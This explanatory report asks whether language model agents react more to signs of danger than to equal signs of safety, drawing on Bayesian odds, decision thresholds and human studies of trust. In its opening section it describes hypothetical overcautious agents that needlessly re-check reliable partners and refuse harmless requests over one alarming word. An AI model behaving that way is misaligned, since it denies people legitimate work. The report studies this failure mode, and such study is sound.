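# Do language model agents react more strongly to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety?

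## The question and how unequal updating is measured

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, a system that predicts text, chooses actions such as running code, sending messages, spending from a budget or handing part of a job to another agent. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. It also has to judge whether a partner, a request or a situation is safe, and revise that judgement as evidence arrives. Asymmetric updating means revising more for evidence in one direction than for equally strong evidence in the other. The question is whether these agents revise their judgements more in response to signs of danger than to equally strong signs of safety.

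Suppose an agent compiles a financial report from figures that a second agent supplies, and it starts with a 20 percent probability that the second agent is unreliable. One figure then fails a spot check. This is a threat cue, meaning evidence that raises the probability of harm. The next figure passes a difficult check, which is a reassurance, meaning evidence that lowers that probability. If the two are equally strong, they should cancel out and the agent should return to 20 percent. If it ends well above 20 percent, the threat cue raised its estimate more than the reassurance lowered it.

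An agent that reacts more strongly to evidence of danger than to evidence of safety would build up unwarranted suspicion over time. It would keep spending resources to check reliable partners, turn down gambles worth taking, and refuse harmless requests because one alarming word outweighed clear signs of an innocent purpose. A partner could too easily talk an agent with the opposite imbalance out of a justified suspicion.

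### What counts as a belief

This report uses "belief" to mean the probability or judgement that a model states or that its choices reveal, without any claim about inner experience. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the word the same way for a model's estimate of a patient's risk.

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it for a probability. This works on every model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, but the stated number could be unrelated to anything else the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by collecting a probability and a decision about the same medical case in separate conversations. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, someone who knows the probability should learn nothing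 more about the patient from the decision, and the decision should shift steadily as the probability rises. The decisions did contain some extra information, though only a little in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, collected sixteen responses to every case and looked for the one hidden number that best predicts them all. A single stated probability captured over 90 percent of that number's predictive performance for the best models, but did much worse for weak ones. A stated probability from a model such as GPT-5.6 Terra therefore deserves more confidence than one from a small open model. Zeng and Zhang ran their controlled experiments on one such small model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

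The measured update can also depend on whether the experimenter asks for both probabilities in the same conversation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events. For almost every combination of a model and an elementary rule of probability, answers from separate conversations broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions were asked in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios. An experimenter who takes the "before" and "after" probabilities from separate conversations may therefore record a shift that no evidence caused.

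Another measure does not rely on the model's own report. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher with access to these probabilities can look up how likely the model was to write "safe" rather than "unsafe". These probabilities are sensitive to the preceding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score of the same answers was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt under which the models had first written them. Unless the surrounding wording stays identical, researchers will mistake the effect of a wording change for a revision of the model's judgment.

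The readings can also differ for the same belief. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that a record of coin tosses changed Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next toss but hardly changed its stated estimate, while a rate given in words changed the stated estimate but hardly changed the prediction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to decode a model's estimate of its opponent from the network's internal activity. The decoded estimates were mostly more accurate than those the model stated.

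Updating can also be measured through choices that have consequences for the agent. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, built a survival game in which four agents must assemble a four-part password, and each knows only its own part. Checking a teammate's part costs a coin, and an agent that skips the check is relying on that teammate. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random, so endless checking is dangerous too. Without any history to go on, models check at very different rates, from about two checks a game for GPT-5.4-mini to about six for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen therefore compares each model with a copy of itself that keeps no memory between games, and measures trust as how much less the model checks than the copy does.

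One doubt about this method is whether its incentives work on models. Experimenters can pay people for careful answers, but Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A coin works as an incentive only if the model is trying to win.

### Equal strength on the scale of odds

To call a warning and a reassurance equally strong takes a scale. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how a probability should change with evidence, supplies one in its odds form. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability held before a new piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Then

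$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

In the financial report example, suppose a failed check is three times as probable with an unreliable partner as with a reliable one, a likelihood ratio of 3. A failed check then raises the odds that the partner is unreliable from 1/4 to 3/4, or from a probability of 20 percent to 43 percent. If a passed check has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, it brings the probability back to 20 percent. An agent that counted the failed check twice would go up to 69 percent and come back down only to 43 percent. After three such pairs, it would reach 87 percent, even though the two checks in each pair should cancel out.

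Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Write $p$ for the probability before the evidence and $p'$ for the probability after it:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

The quantity $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. With natural logarithms, a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 1.10 to it and a ratio of 1/3 subtracts 1.10, whatever the prior. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) test whether this identity holds when both sides are computed from the model's own token probabilities, so they measure self-consistency. Sobotka and colleagues get the likelihood ratio from outside the model, by drawing the opponent from types with known strategies. For example, if a hostile type plays B three times in four and a friendly type plays it one time in four, a single B has a likelihood ratio of 3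 and a single A has a ratio of 1/3, so the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

Symmetric updating can now have an exact meaning: evidence with a likelihood ratio of $L$ and evidence with a ratio of $1/L$ move the agent's log-odds equally far in opposite directions. This asks for less than correct updating does. An agent that moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires, both ways, is symmetric and wrong. (Under-reaction of this sort is common; every model that Imran and colleagues tested moved less than expected.)

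In practice researchers fit an equation to many revisions. A form that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, and that *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), an economics study with human participants, builds on, gives the prior and the evidence separate weights:

$$\text{log-odds after} = a \times \text{log-odds before} + b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio}).$$

Estimating $b$ separately for warnings and reassurances measures unequal updating directly. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their confidence in an AI system, includes a model with two slopes of this kind. A single slope would miss the imbalance. So would a correlation such as the one Imran and colleagues report, because a language model could count every warning double and still produce updates that correlate strongly with the expected ones. The weight $a$ also matters, because if it is below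 1, the prior and earlier evidence lose influence and the final estimate depends on which item came last. Presenting the items in both orders shows whether this happens.

Two predictions can also have the same percentage but rest on different amounts of evidence. Li and colleagues point out that one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both predict heads at 50 percent, but the next toss moves the first prediction far more. If an observer starts out treating every possible rate of heads as equally likely, one more head raises the prediction to 60 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second. A fair comparison of warnings and reassurance therefore needs the same amount of earlier evidence for both. Otherwise, a bad act by a new partner will seem to count for more than a good act by an old partner simply because the new partner has no record.

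The likelihood ratios are usually unknown outside games and coin tosses. Zeng and Zhang matched worsening and improving evidence by equal changes in monitor readings. They moved breathing rate up or down by 4, 8 or 14 breaths a minute, with paired changes in oxygen saturation and oxygen supply. But equal changes may not be equally strong evidence. Saturation cannot exceed 100 percent, so a patient at 96 percent can fall by seven points but cannot rise by seven, and a larger response to the fall may be medically appropriate.

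### Percentage points and headroom

Many results are in percentage points, which are misleading near the ends of the scale. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a prior of 50 percent to 75 percent, a change of 25 points, but it raises a prior of 1 percent to only 2.9 percent, a change of less than 2 points. Percentage points can also make balanced updating look unequal. If a perfect Bayesian starts with a 10 percent probability of danger, a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that probability by 15 points, to 25 percent, while an equally strong reassurance lowers it by 6.4 points, to 3.6 percent. Measured in points, the agent seems to react more than twice as strongly to danger as to safety, even though it has no imbalance. If it started at 90 percent, it would seem to react more strongly to safety.

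The cause is headroom, the distance a probability can still move before it reaches 0 or 1. At 10 percent there are 90 points above and 10 below. Zeng and Zhang correct for this by dividing each rise by the room above the prior and each fall by the room below it:

$$\frac{\text{rise}}{100-\text{prior}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{fall}}{\text{prior}}.$$

The correction is worth making, since it reversed the sign of their result for the weakest evidence, but it overcorrects. For the perfect Bayesian with a prior of 10 percent, it gives 15/90, or 0.17, for the warning and 6.4/10, or 0.64, for the reassurance, which makes the agent look far too easily reassured. The two directions are equal in points, shares of headroom and log-odds only when the prior is 50 percent.

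Log-odds need no such correction, which is why *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses them to add up the shifts from successive pieces of evidence. But an answer of exactly 0 or 100 percent has infinite log-odds, and rounding has a large effect near those extremes. Answering 1 percent instead of 2 changes the log-odds by 0.7, almost two-thirds of the effect of a likelihood ratio of 3.

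Falls in probability can be larger than rises simply because there is more room to fall. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), the size of falls relative to rises in the probability of the correct answer was roughly proportional to the model's starting odds. Those odds equal the room below the starting probability divided by the room above it, so a model that always moved a fixed share of the available distance would produce the same pattern without giving bad evidence any special weight.

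### Four patterns that look alike

Unequal updating is only one reason an agent might seem jumpy. Another is a static tilt, a tendency towards pessimistic estimates that exists before the new evidence arrives (the tilt can also be optimistic). An agent may also have a low decision threshold, meaning that it stops, checks or refuses even when it thinks the probability of danger is low. The right threshold depends on how bad it would be to miss a danger compared with reacting to a false alarm. Finally, an agent may give too much weight to any evidence that contradicts its current view, so that it overreacts to warnings when it expects safety and to reassurances when it expects danger.

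The table shows how four invented agents respond to a single piece of evidence, either a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 or a reassurance with a ratio of 1/3. The record supports a 10 percent probability of danger in the warning case and 90 percent in the reassurance case. All entries are percentages.

| Agent | Case 1: start | After warning | After reassurance | Case 2: start | After warning | After reassurance |
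|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 25 | 3.6 | 90 | 96.4 | 75 |
| Counts warnings double | 10 | 50 | 3.6 | 90 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Static tilt (odds of danger three times too high) | 25 | 50 | 10 | 96.4 | 98.8 | 90 |
| Counts contradicting evidence double | 10 | 50 | 3.6 | 90 | 96.4 | 50 |

After a warning in the first case, three of the four agents are at 50 percent, and the tilt shows in the starting number. The agent that counts warnings double and the agent that counts evidence against its current belief double have identical figures until the starting point is 90 percent, where the second agent reacts too strongly to good news. An experiment that always begins with a partner who seems fine therefore cannot distinguish them.

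The table has no row for a low stopping threshold because a low threshold doesn't distort the agent's beliefs. Suppose the first agent stops when its estimated probability of danger reaches 20 percent, and its current estimate is 10 percent. A warning raises the estimate to 25 percent, so the agent stops. An equally strong reassurance lowers it to 3.6 percent, and the agent carries on. An observer who saw only these actions would conclude that the agent responds to warnings but not to reassurances, even though its beliefs update symmetrically.

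Separating a tilt from a threshold requires measuring beliefs as well as recording actions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that may decline to answer a question. It describes two stages, in which the model first forms a level of confidence and then applies a threshold to decide whether to answer. Smolin and Wilder estimate the threshold as the belief at which a model is equally likely to act or not. Chen uses a memoryless copy to subtract a model's usual caution, whether that comes from a tilt or from a threshold. But the threshold still affects how much a model's checking changes when its belief changes, so the number of extra checks after a failure does not measure how far the model revised its belief.

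## When a rational agent reacts more to bad news

An agent that follows Bayes' rule exactly can drop a partner after one failure and need a long run of successes before it trusts that partner again. Sometimes a failure is stronger evidence than a success. Sometimes the agent's beliefs are accurate, but trusting a bad partner would do it far more harm than rejecting a good one. An agent that stops working with a partner also gets no further evidence about it, so an undeserved bad impression can last longer than an undeserved good one. An observer could mistake any of these for an excessive reaction to danger.

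### One failure against eight successes

Suppose that reliable partners fail on 2 percent of their tasks and unreliable partners on 30 percent. A failure is then 15 times as likely with an unreliable partner as with a reliable one (30/2), while a success is only 1.4 times as likely with a reliable partner as with an unreliable one (98/70). A failure therefore shifts the agent's log-odds by 2.71 and a success shifts them back by 0.34, so it takes about eight successes to offset one failure. Psychologists use the term diagnosticity for how well evidence separates the hypotheses, which the likelihood ratio measures.

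An agent that is 80 percent sure its partner is reliable holds odds of 4 to 1. A failure divides those odds by 15, which lowers the agent's belief to about 21 percent. A success multiplies them by 1.4, which raises the belief to about 85 percent. The 59-point drop and the 5-point rise are both exactly what the evidence supports.

This doesn't make the agent drift towards suspicion, because failures are rare. Given its beliefs, the agent should expect a failure with probability 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 7.6 percent, and a success with probability 92.4 percent. Its expected change in belief, in percentage points, is

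$$0.076 \times (-58.9) + 0.924 \times (+4.85) \approx 0.$$

The same holds for any prior and any failure rates. If $H$ is the hypothesis that the partner is reliable and $e$ runs over the possible results, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(e \mid H)\,P(H) = P(H).$$

An agent that expected the next result to lower its trust on average should have lowered its trust already.

Experimenters can use this to check an agent. They can tell it that 80 percent of partners are reliable, supply partners in that proportion, and average its revisions after one task. A correct agent's revisions average zero, even if they are much larger after failures than after successes. If an agent counted every failure twice, its trust would fall to 1.7 percent after a failure instead of 21 percent, and it would lose about 1.5 points of trust on average.

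The imbalance reverses when success is rarer than failure and provides stronger evidence. Suppose a stranger claims to be a colleague, and the agent asks for the code name of an internal project, which 30 percent of genuine colleagues and 2 percent of impostors know. If the agent initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the stranger is genuine, a correct answer raises that to 79 percent, while a wrong answer lowers it only to 15 percent. The agent may look gullible here and jumpy with the unreliable partner, though it updates correctly in both cases.

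The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the 1980s that diagnosticity explains much of the extra weight people give to bad information about each other. Honest people rarely steal, but thieves behave honestly most of the time, so a theft is better evidence about character than a returned wallet. For ability, an impressive win is better evidence than a loss, because a strong chess player sometimes loses to a weak one but a beginner almost never beats a master. Their account therefore predicts that good information carries more weight for traits like ability, and *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) credits them with finding this reversal.

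A rare event isn't necessarily diagnostic. If reliable and unreliable partners both failed 2 percent of the time, a failure would be rare, but it would be no evidence of which kind a partner was. People may react to rarity anyway. *Negativity Bias*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes experiments by Sperlich and Unkelbach in which neutral shapes appeared alongside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. When four shapes had pleasant pictures and one had an unpleasant picture, the unpleasant picture had the stronger effect on how much people liked its shape, and the pleasant picture had the stronger effect when the proportions were reversed. Unusual items are easier to remember, which may fully explain these results. A test that puts one warning in a long run of reassuring messages could produce the same effect in a language model, and it would look like a special sensitivity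 to danger.

Counting an agent's verdicts doesn't show how it weighs the evidence either. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (Eissa, Gold and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which an observer sees a few balls and must decide which of two equally likely jars they came from. In one version, red balls make up 20 percent of one jar and 10 percent of the other, and the rest are blue. A red ball favours the first jar by a likelihood ratio of 2, and a blue ball favours the second by only 9/8, so an ideal observer gives a red ball almost six times the weight on a log scale.

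Suppose the first jar represents danger and the red balls are warnings. Given ten balls, the ideal observer answers "dangerous" if at least two are red, because it gives a red ball far more weight than a blue one. Although each jar is the source half the time, the observer still answers "safe" 56 percent of the time because red balls are scarce.

### Caution that follows from costs

The stakes can make an agent's actions lopsided even when its evidence is balanced. Let $p$ be the probability of danger, $G$ the gain from proceeding if the situation is safe, and $L$ the loss if it is not. If stopping is worth zero, proceeding is worth

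$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L,$$

which is positive only when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

An agent's decision threshold is the probability of danger above which it should take a precaution. The threshold is 50 percent when a needless precaution and a missed danger are equally harmful. If skipping a check saves one hour when a figure is correct but loses a net nine hours when it is faulty, the agent should skip the check only while the probability of a fault is below 10 percent. If the net loss is 99 hours, the threshold is 1 percent.

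An agent can look timid without believing that the stakes are extreme, because even a modest difference in costs can justify taking precautions against an unlikely danger. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, prove that the threshold of belief needed to trigger a precaution falls fastest when the costs of the two possible errors are nearly equal. Raising the loss from one to four times the gain lowers the threshold from 50 to 20 percent, while raising it from four to 99 times the gain lowers the threshold by only another 19 points, to 1 percent.

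Suppose the agent with 80 percent trust in its partner has the 10 percent threshold. It puts the probability of a fault in the next task at 7.6 percent, which is below the threshold, so it relies on the partner. A success lowers the probability to 6.2 percent and the agent continues, but a failure raises it to 24 percent and the agent stops. It would then need seven successes in a row before relying on the partner again. The uneven evidence and the unequal harm from the two kinds of error together make the behaviour look much more one-sided than either would alone.

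In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses this reasoning to explain why the body's defences so often respond when there is no threat. Coughing, vomiting and panic do little harm compared with the harm they can prevent, so a well-adjusted defence produces many false alarms, as a smoke detector does over burnt toast. In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and always works, while an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000 calories, so the animal should run whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 percent. (This is the same threshold, with $G$ equal to the 100 calories saved by staying and $L$ to the other 9,900 lost in an attack.) If the probability is exactly 1 percent each time, on average 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary. The 100 escapes together use as many calories as would be lost in the one attack they prevent,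 so the animal breaks even.

An agent with better information can stay safe with fewer false alarms. In simulations reported in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals and small groups evolved a bias towards the cautious answer when missing a signal was very harmful. Large cooperative groups did not, because they could catch most real signals and avoid most false alarms without that bias. The reasonable amount of caution therefore depends on both the stakes and how well an agent can tell danger from safety.

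Error management theory applies the same idea to the evolution of human judgement. It predicts that where one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than another, natural selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful one. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in a place where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as retreating needlessly, the animal should retreat even when what it sees is five times as probable if the object is a stick as if it is a snake, which leaves only about a 2 percent chance of a snake. By the same reasoning, if snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the animal should ignore fairly good evidence of one.

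The theory also predicts boldness when missing an opportunity is the worse mistake. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a bet that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 1 percent and otherwise loses one dollar. A sensible person accepts the bet while knowing the odds exactly, and nearly always loses a dollar.

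### Why cautious action does not require a distorted belief

The bettor in that example doesn't expect to win, and the animal that retreats at 2 percent doesn't have to think it has seen a snake. McKay and Efferson object that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction between belief and behaviour by treating "adopting a belief" as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, an agent is clearly justified in biasing its behaviour so that it makes the less serious mistake more often. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, and it works best with accurate probabilities.

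An agent that also exaggerates the probability of danger counts the harm twice, because its threshold already accounts for it. An agent with the 10 percent threshold that triples the odds of danger stops when the true probability is only 3.6 percent. At a true probability of 5 percent, it gives up an average of half an hour per task (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9) by not proceeding. The distortion also affects other decisions. An agent may use its estimate of a partner's reliability to decide whether to check a figure, whether to assign another job and what to tell its user. These decisions have different consequences, but they can all use one accurate estimate if each has its own threshold.

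Cautious behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what an agent believes about danger. McKay and Efferson model a decision-maker who is unsure whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and find three separate ways to increase caution. The decision-maker can think danger more probable, think the worse mistake more harmful, or become more confident that one mistake is worse in this situation. Any one of these changes is enough, and so are many combinations, including some in which one of the three shifts towards less caution. A language model might refuse to run a command because it judges harm to be probable, or because it judges harm to be unlikely but disastrous.

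The best argument for a distorted belief is that it can be a simple substitute for a correct threshold. Suppose an agent can only act on whichever possibility it thinks more likely, so its threshold is fixed at 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should stop when the probability of danger reaches 10 percent. Multiplying its odds of danger by nine makes it do this, because it then believes a true probability of 10 percent is 50 percent. It makes the same choices as an accurate agent with the right threshold.

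*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) gives reasons why evolution might have produced a built-in bias like this. Brains often lack reliable information about how likely outcomes are and how much harm they would do, and combining many variables takes effort and introduces errors. A built-in bias may be faster and take less effort, and it may be easier to evolve from existing mechanisms. Natural selection can also fail to replace the bias with a better solution if every path to that solution passes through something worse.

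McKay and Efferson accept the possibility, but only if some constraint rules out accurate beliefs, and they say that constraint still has to be explained. In their example of an approaching sound, expecting the object too early is better than expecting it too late, but an accurate estimate combined with an early reaction is better still. A biased belief also suits only one ratio of harm between the two mistakes. If they became equally harmful, the agent that multiplies its odds by nine would still stop at a 10 percent probability of danger, when it should carry on up to 50 percent. A language model could develop a similar bias if training rewarded caution without rewarding accurate probabilities. The evolutionary argument makes that conceivable, but it isn't evidence that it has happened.

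A distorted belief can also be hard to notice. Efferson and colleagues modelled decision-makers who sometimes misread a reassuring signal as a warning, and found that beliefs still tend to move in the right direction unless the distortion is strong. The same is true in the partner example. Because 98 percent of a reliable partner's results are successes, an agent that gave each failure double weight would still come to trust that partner, but more slowly. It would have to give failures about six times their proper weight before its log-odds stopped rising on average. An experiment that only tests whether an agent eventually trusts good partners would therefore miss a substantial bias.

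### Errors that never get corrected

So far the agent has seen every result, but in practice it often learns about an option only by using it. Suppose an option succeeds 90 percent of the time, and every agent abandons it after the first failure. The probability of ten tries without a failure is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, so 65 percent of the agents quit within ten tries. One in ten quits after the first try, with no successes. If each agent reported the share of its tries that had succeeded when it quit, the reports would average 74 percent, 16 points below the option's true success rate, even though every report was accurate.

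The problem remains even if the agent updates carefully instead of quitting at the first failure. The agent with 80 percent initial trust and a 10 percent threshold will drop a partner that fails before it has built up seven successes. That happens to 92 percent of unreliable partners, but also to 13 percent of reliable ones. If the agent sees no more of a partner's work after dropping it, those 13 percent can never regain its trust. An unreliable partner that the agent wrongly trusts, however, will soon fail again, and the agent can then correct its mistake.

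Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and never sits on a cold one again. Their 2001 paper, *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, shows that repeating what has worked creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk. Learning more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory reduces the bias, but the learner then also sticks longer with options that really are poor. Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners that use an unpromising option less often without abandoning it, so the effect can also affect an agent that gives a doubtful partner fewer jobs.

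The clearest experimental evidence comes from Fazio and colleagues, who had students play a computer game about beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added 10 units of energy or took 10 away. Players found out what a bean did only by eating it. In a test afterwards, 88 students correctly classified 77 percent of the bad beans but only 61 percent of the good ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Players who mistook a good bean for a bad one didn't eat it, so they never discovered the mistake.

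A second experiment, with 208 students, tested this explanation by showing half of them what a rejected bean would have done. Players who saw only the results of their own choices learned the bad beans much better than the good ones, but this gap disappeared among players who saw the results for every bean. If people simply paid more attention to bad outcomes, the gap should have appeared in both groups. In a further experiment, the gap was smaller when good beans earned 10 points and bad ones lost 2, which encouraged players to try more beans, than when good beans earned 2 and bad ones lost 10.

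Players also judged beans they had never seen before, and they tended to call a new bean bad even when it was equally similar to known good and bad beans. Avoidance doesn't fully explain this, because players did it even when they saw every outcome. The tendency also remained after Fazio and colleagues adjusted for how well each player had learned the good and bad beans. It is a better candidate for a real negativity bias than the difference in learning is.

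Avoidance isn't specific to humans, either. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues explored the same idea with a small neural network that learned to separate good inputs from bad ones. For language model agents, much depends on how they act on distrust. If a suspicious agent stops working with a partner, it stops getting evidence about that partner. If it checks the partner's work more closely, it gets more evidence, and unjustified trust may then last longer than unjustified distrust.

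The threshold $G/(G+L)$ is calculated as if each task were the last. When many tasks lie ahead, trying a partner again also gives the agent information about that partner. A far-sighted agent can therefore benefit from giving a partner it doubts another small job at slightly unfavourable odds. How unfavourable the odds can be depends on how many tasks remain and what else the agent could do with them.

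### What a test must hold fixed

An experimenter can't call an imbalance a bias without knowing how strong each piece of evidence is. The simplest design is to tell the agent symmetric failure rates, such as 30 percent for reliable partners and 70 percent for unreliable ones, so that a failure and a success are equally strong evidence. If the instructions omit the rates, the model has to assume its own. A model that assumes reliable partners almost never fail is right to react strongly to a failure, and the experimenter can't tell whether a strong reaction comes from that assumption or from bias.

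It also helps to run the 2 and 30 percent example again with the success and failure rates swapped, so that successes are rare. An agent that overreacts to failures in the first version and to successes in the second gives too much weight to rare events. Only an agent that overreacts to failures in both is overreacting to bad news in particular.

Raising the potential loss while keeping the evidence the same may change what the agent does, but it should not change the probability it states. If only the agent's choices are available, the correct threshold is 50 percent when both kinds of error are equally bad. The model may still apply penalties that the instructions don't mention, for example because it has learned to avoid approving anything that looks unsafe.

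In a test for bias, the choices also have to affect what the agent earns. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which people predicted hits and misses in a random sequence and behaved as if hits came in streaks. Both kinds of correct guess paid the same, which removed the problem of unequal costs. But the sequence was equivalent to fair coin tosses, so every guessing strategy earned the same on average, and someone who knew this could still have guessed in streaks. A trust game in which checking and not checking pay equally well would have the same weakness.

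To rule out avoidance, each agent should see the same record whatever it chooses, including the results of options it turned down. Even then, unequal learning rates aren't necessarily a mistake. (A learning rate is how far an agent moves its estimate toward the actual outcome, as a fraction of the gap between them.) In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) trained idealised agents to earn as much as possible in tasks with two options. These agents learned more from good surprises than from bad ones about the option they had chosen, and more from bad surprises than from good ones about the option they had passed over. A language model in such a task should therefore be compared with an agent optimised for that task, which may not have equal learning rates.

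Finally, the experiment needs enough trials to separate a pessimistic prior from an excessive weight on warnings. Eissa and colleagues tested this on simulated data before fitting their models to people's answers. They left out a model that allowed both a skewed prior and a wrong weight on the rare balls, because it was too hard to identify from the 42 answers they collected in each condition. Researchers can collect thousands of answers from a language model and ask for a probability each time, which makes the two much easier to tell apart.

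## What studies of people found

Psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether people respond more strongly to good news or to bad news, and their results conflict. In some experiments, bad news about an institution changes opinions more than good news does. In others, good news changes people's views more, at least when the news is about themselves. Several careful studies find neither pattern.

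### The nuclear plant survey

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) described trust as fragile, because a single mishap can destroy what took a long time to build. The claim that people lose trust more easily than they gain it is now called trust asymmetry. Slovic's evidence was a survey in which participants read 45 invented news items and rated how much each one would raise or lower their trust in the managers of a fictitious nuclear power plant. The archived record of the survey, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), adds that participants rated each item as though it were the only one.

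Slovic published only the share of people who gave the most extreme answers. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports averages of all the answers from its 103 participants. On a scale from -7 to +7, the bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points and the good items raised it by 3.07.

But the items were not equally strong evidence. The bad ones included falsified records and employees drunk on the job, while the good ones included donations to local charities and a year without problems. A badly run plant can easily go a year without problems, so such a year shows little about its managers. Slovic recognised this problem and asked how many good events one day of safe operation should count as. Other good news only confirms what people already assume. Most people probably expect a nuclear plant to keep decent records, so learning that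 it does gives them little reason to change their minds.

*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) tested part of this explanation. White and Eiser sorted Slovic's items into single events, such as an accident, and policies, such as careful staff training. A policy covers many occasions, so it should be better evidence of how managers usually behave. They then ran a new survey of 36 people with items written to make the distinction clearer. The table shows the average effects on trust in the nuclear plant's managers. The original survey used a scale from -7 to +7 and the new one used -3 to +3, so only figures from the same survey are comparable.

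| Survey and type of news | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Original survey, single events | 2.50 | 5.10 |
| Original survey, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New survey, single events | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| New survey, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both surveys, a single bad event had about twice the effect of a single good one. For policies, the gap was much smaller in the original survey and absent in the new one. So people give extra weight to only some kinds of bad news, and much of Slovic's result could have arisen because the good events were weak or vague evidence.

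### What people already believed

Nuclear power was also unpopular, so bad news about it agreed with what many participants already thought. White and Eiser tested the same kinds of news about the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively, and found that overall, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. Single bad events still had more effect than single good ones, so the reversal came from news about policies.

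Other surveys also found that existing opinions matter to how people respond to news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, asked about the nuclear and food industries. People who distrusted an industry reported less trust than others after both good and bad news about it. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also judged bad news more informative than good news.

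Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events had more effect overall, but people with clear opinions for or against the technology mostly interpreted events in line with those opinions. Bad events still had more effect on people in the middle, who had no strong opinion for the news to confirm. This is the best evidence in these surveys for a real negativity bias, although the good and bad events may again have differed in strength.

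In the surveys, people who already trusted an industry reacted more strongly to good news than to bad news. Headroom doesn't explain this influence of existing opinions, because these people had little room to trust the industry more and a lot of room to trust it less.

Psychologists usually explain the pattern as a desire for consistency, which leads people to explain away whatever conflicts with their opinions. Some of this is reasonable, because an unlikely report is more likely to be false. Suppose that dishonest managers falsify records half the time and honest ones never do. A newspaper reports every real case, but also wrongly reports falsification in 2 percent of the cases where none occurred. A reader who starts with a 5 percent probability that the managers are dishonest should think there is a 44 percent chance that such a report is false. For a reader who starts at 50 percent,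 that chance should be only 6 percent. The trusting reader is right to doubt the report more, but both readers should change their log-odds of dishonesty by the same amount, because the report is 25.5 times as likely if the managers are dishonest as if they are honest.

Established opinions can change little even after a major disaster. Eiser and White describe a survey on nuclear power that researchers happened to send out shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. When the researchers contacted the same people afterwards, opposition to a nuclear plant about 16 kilometres away had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

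### Negativity bias

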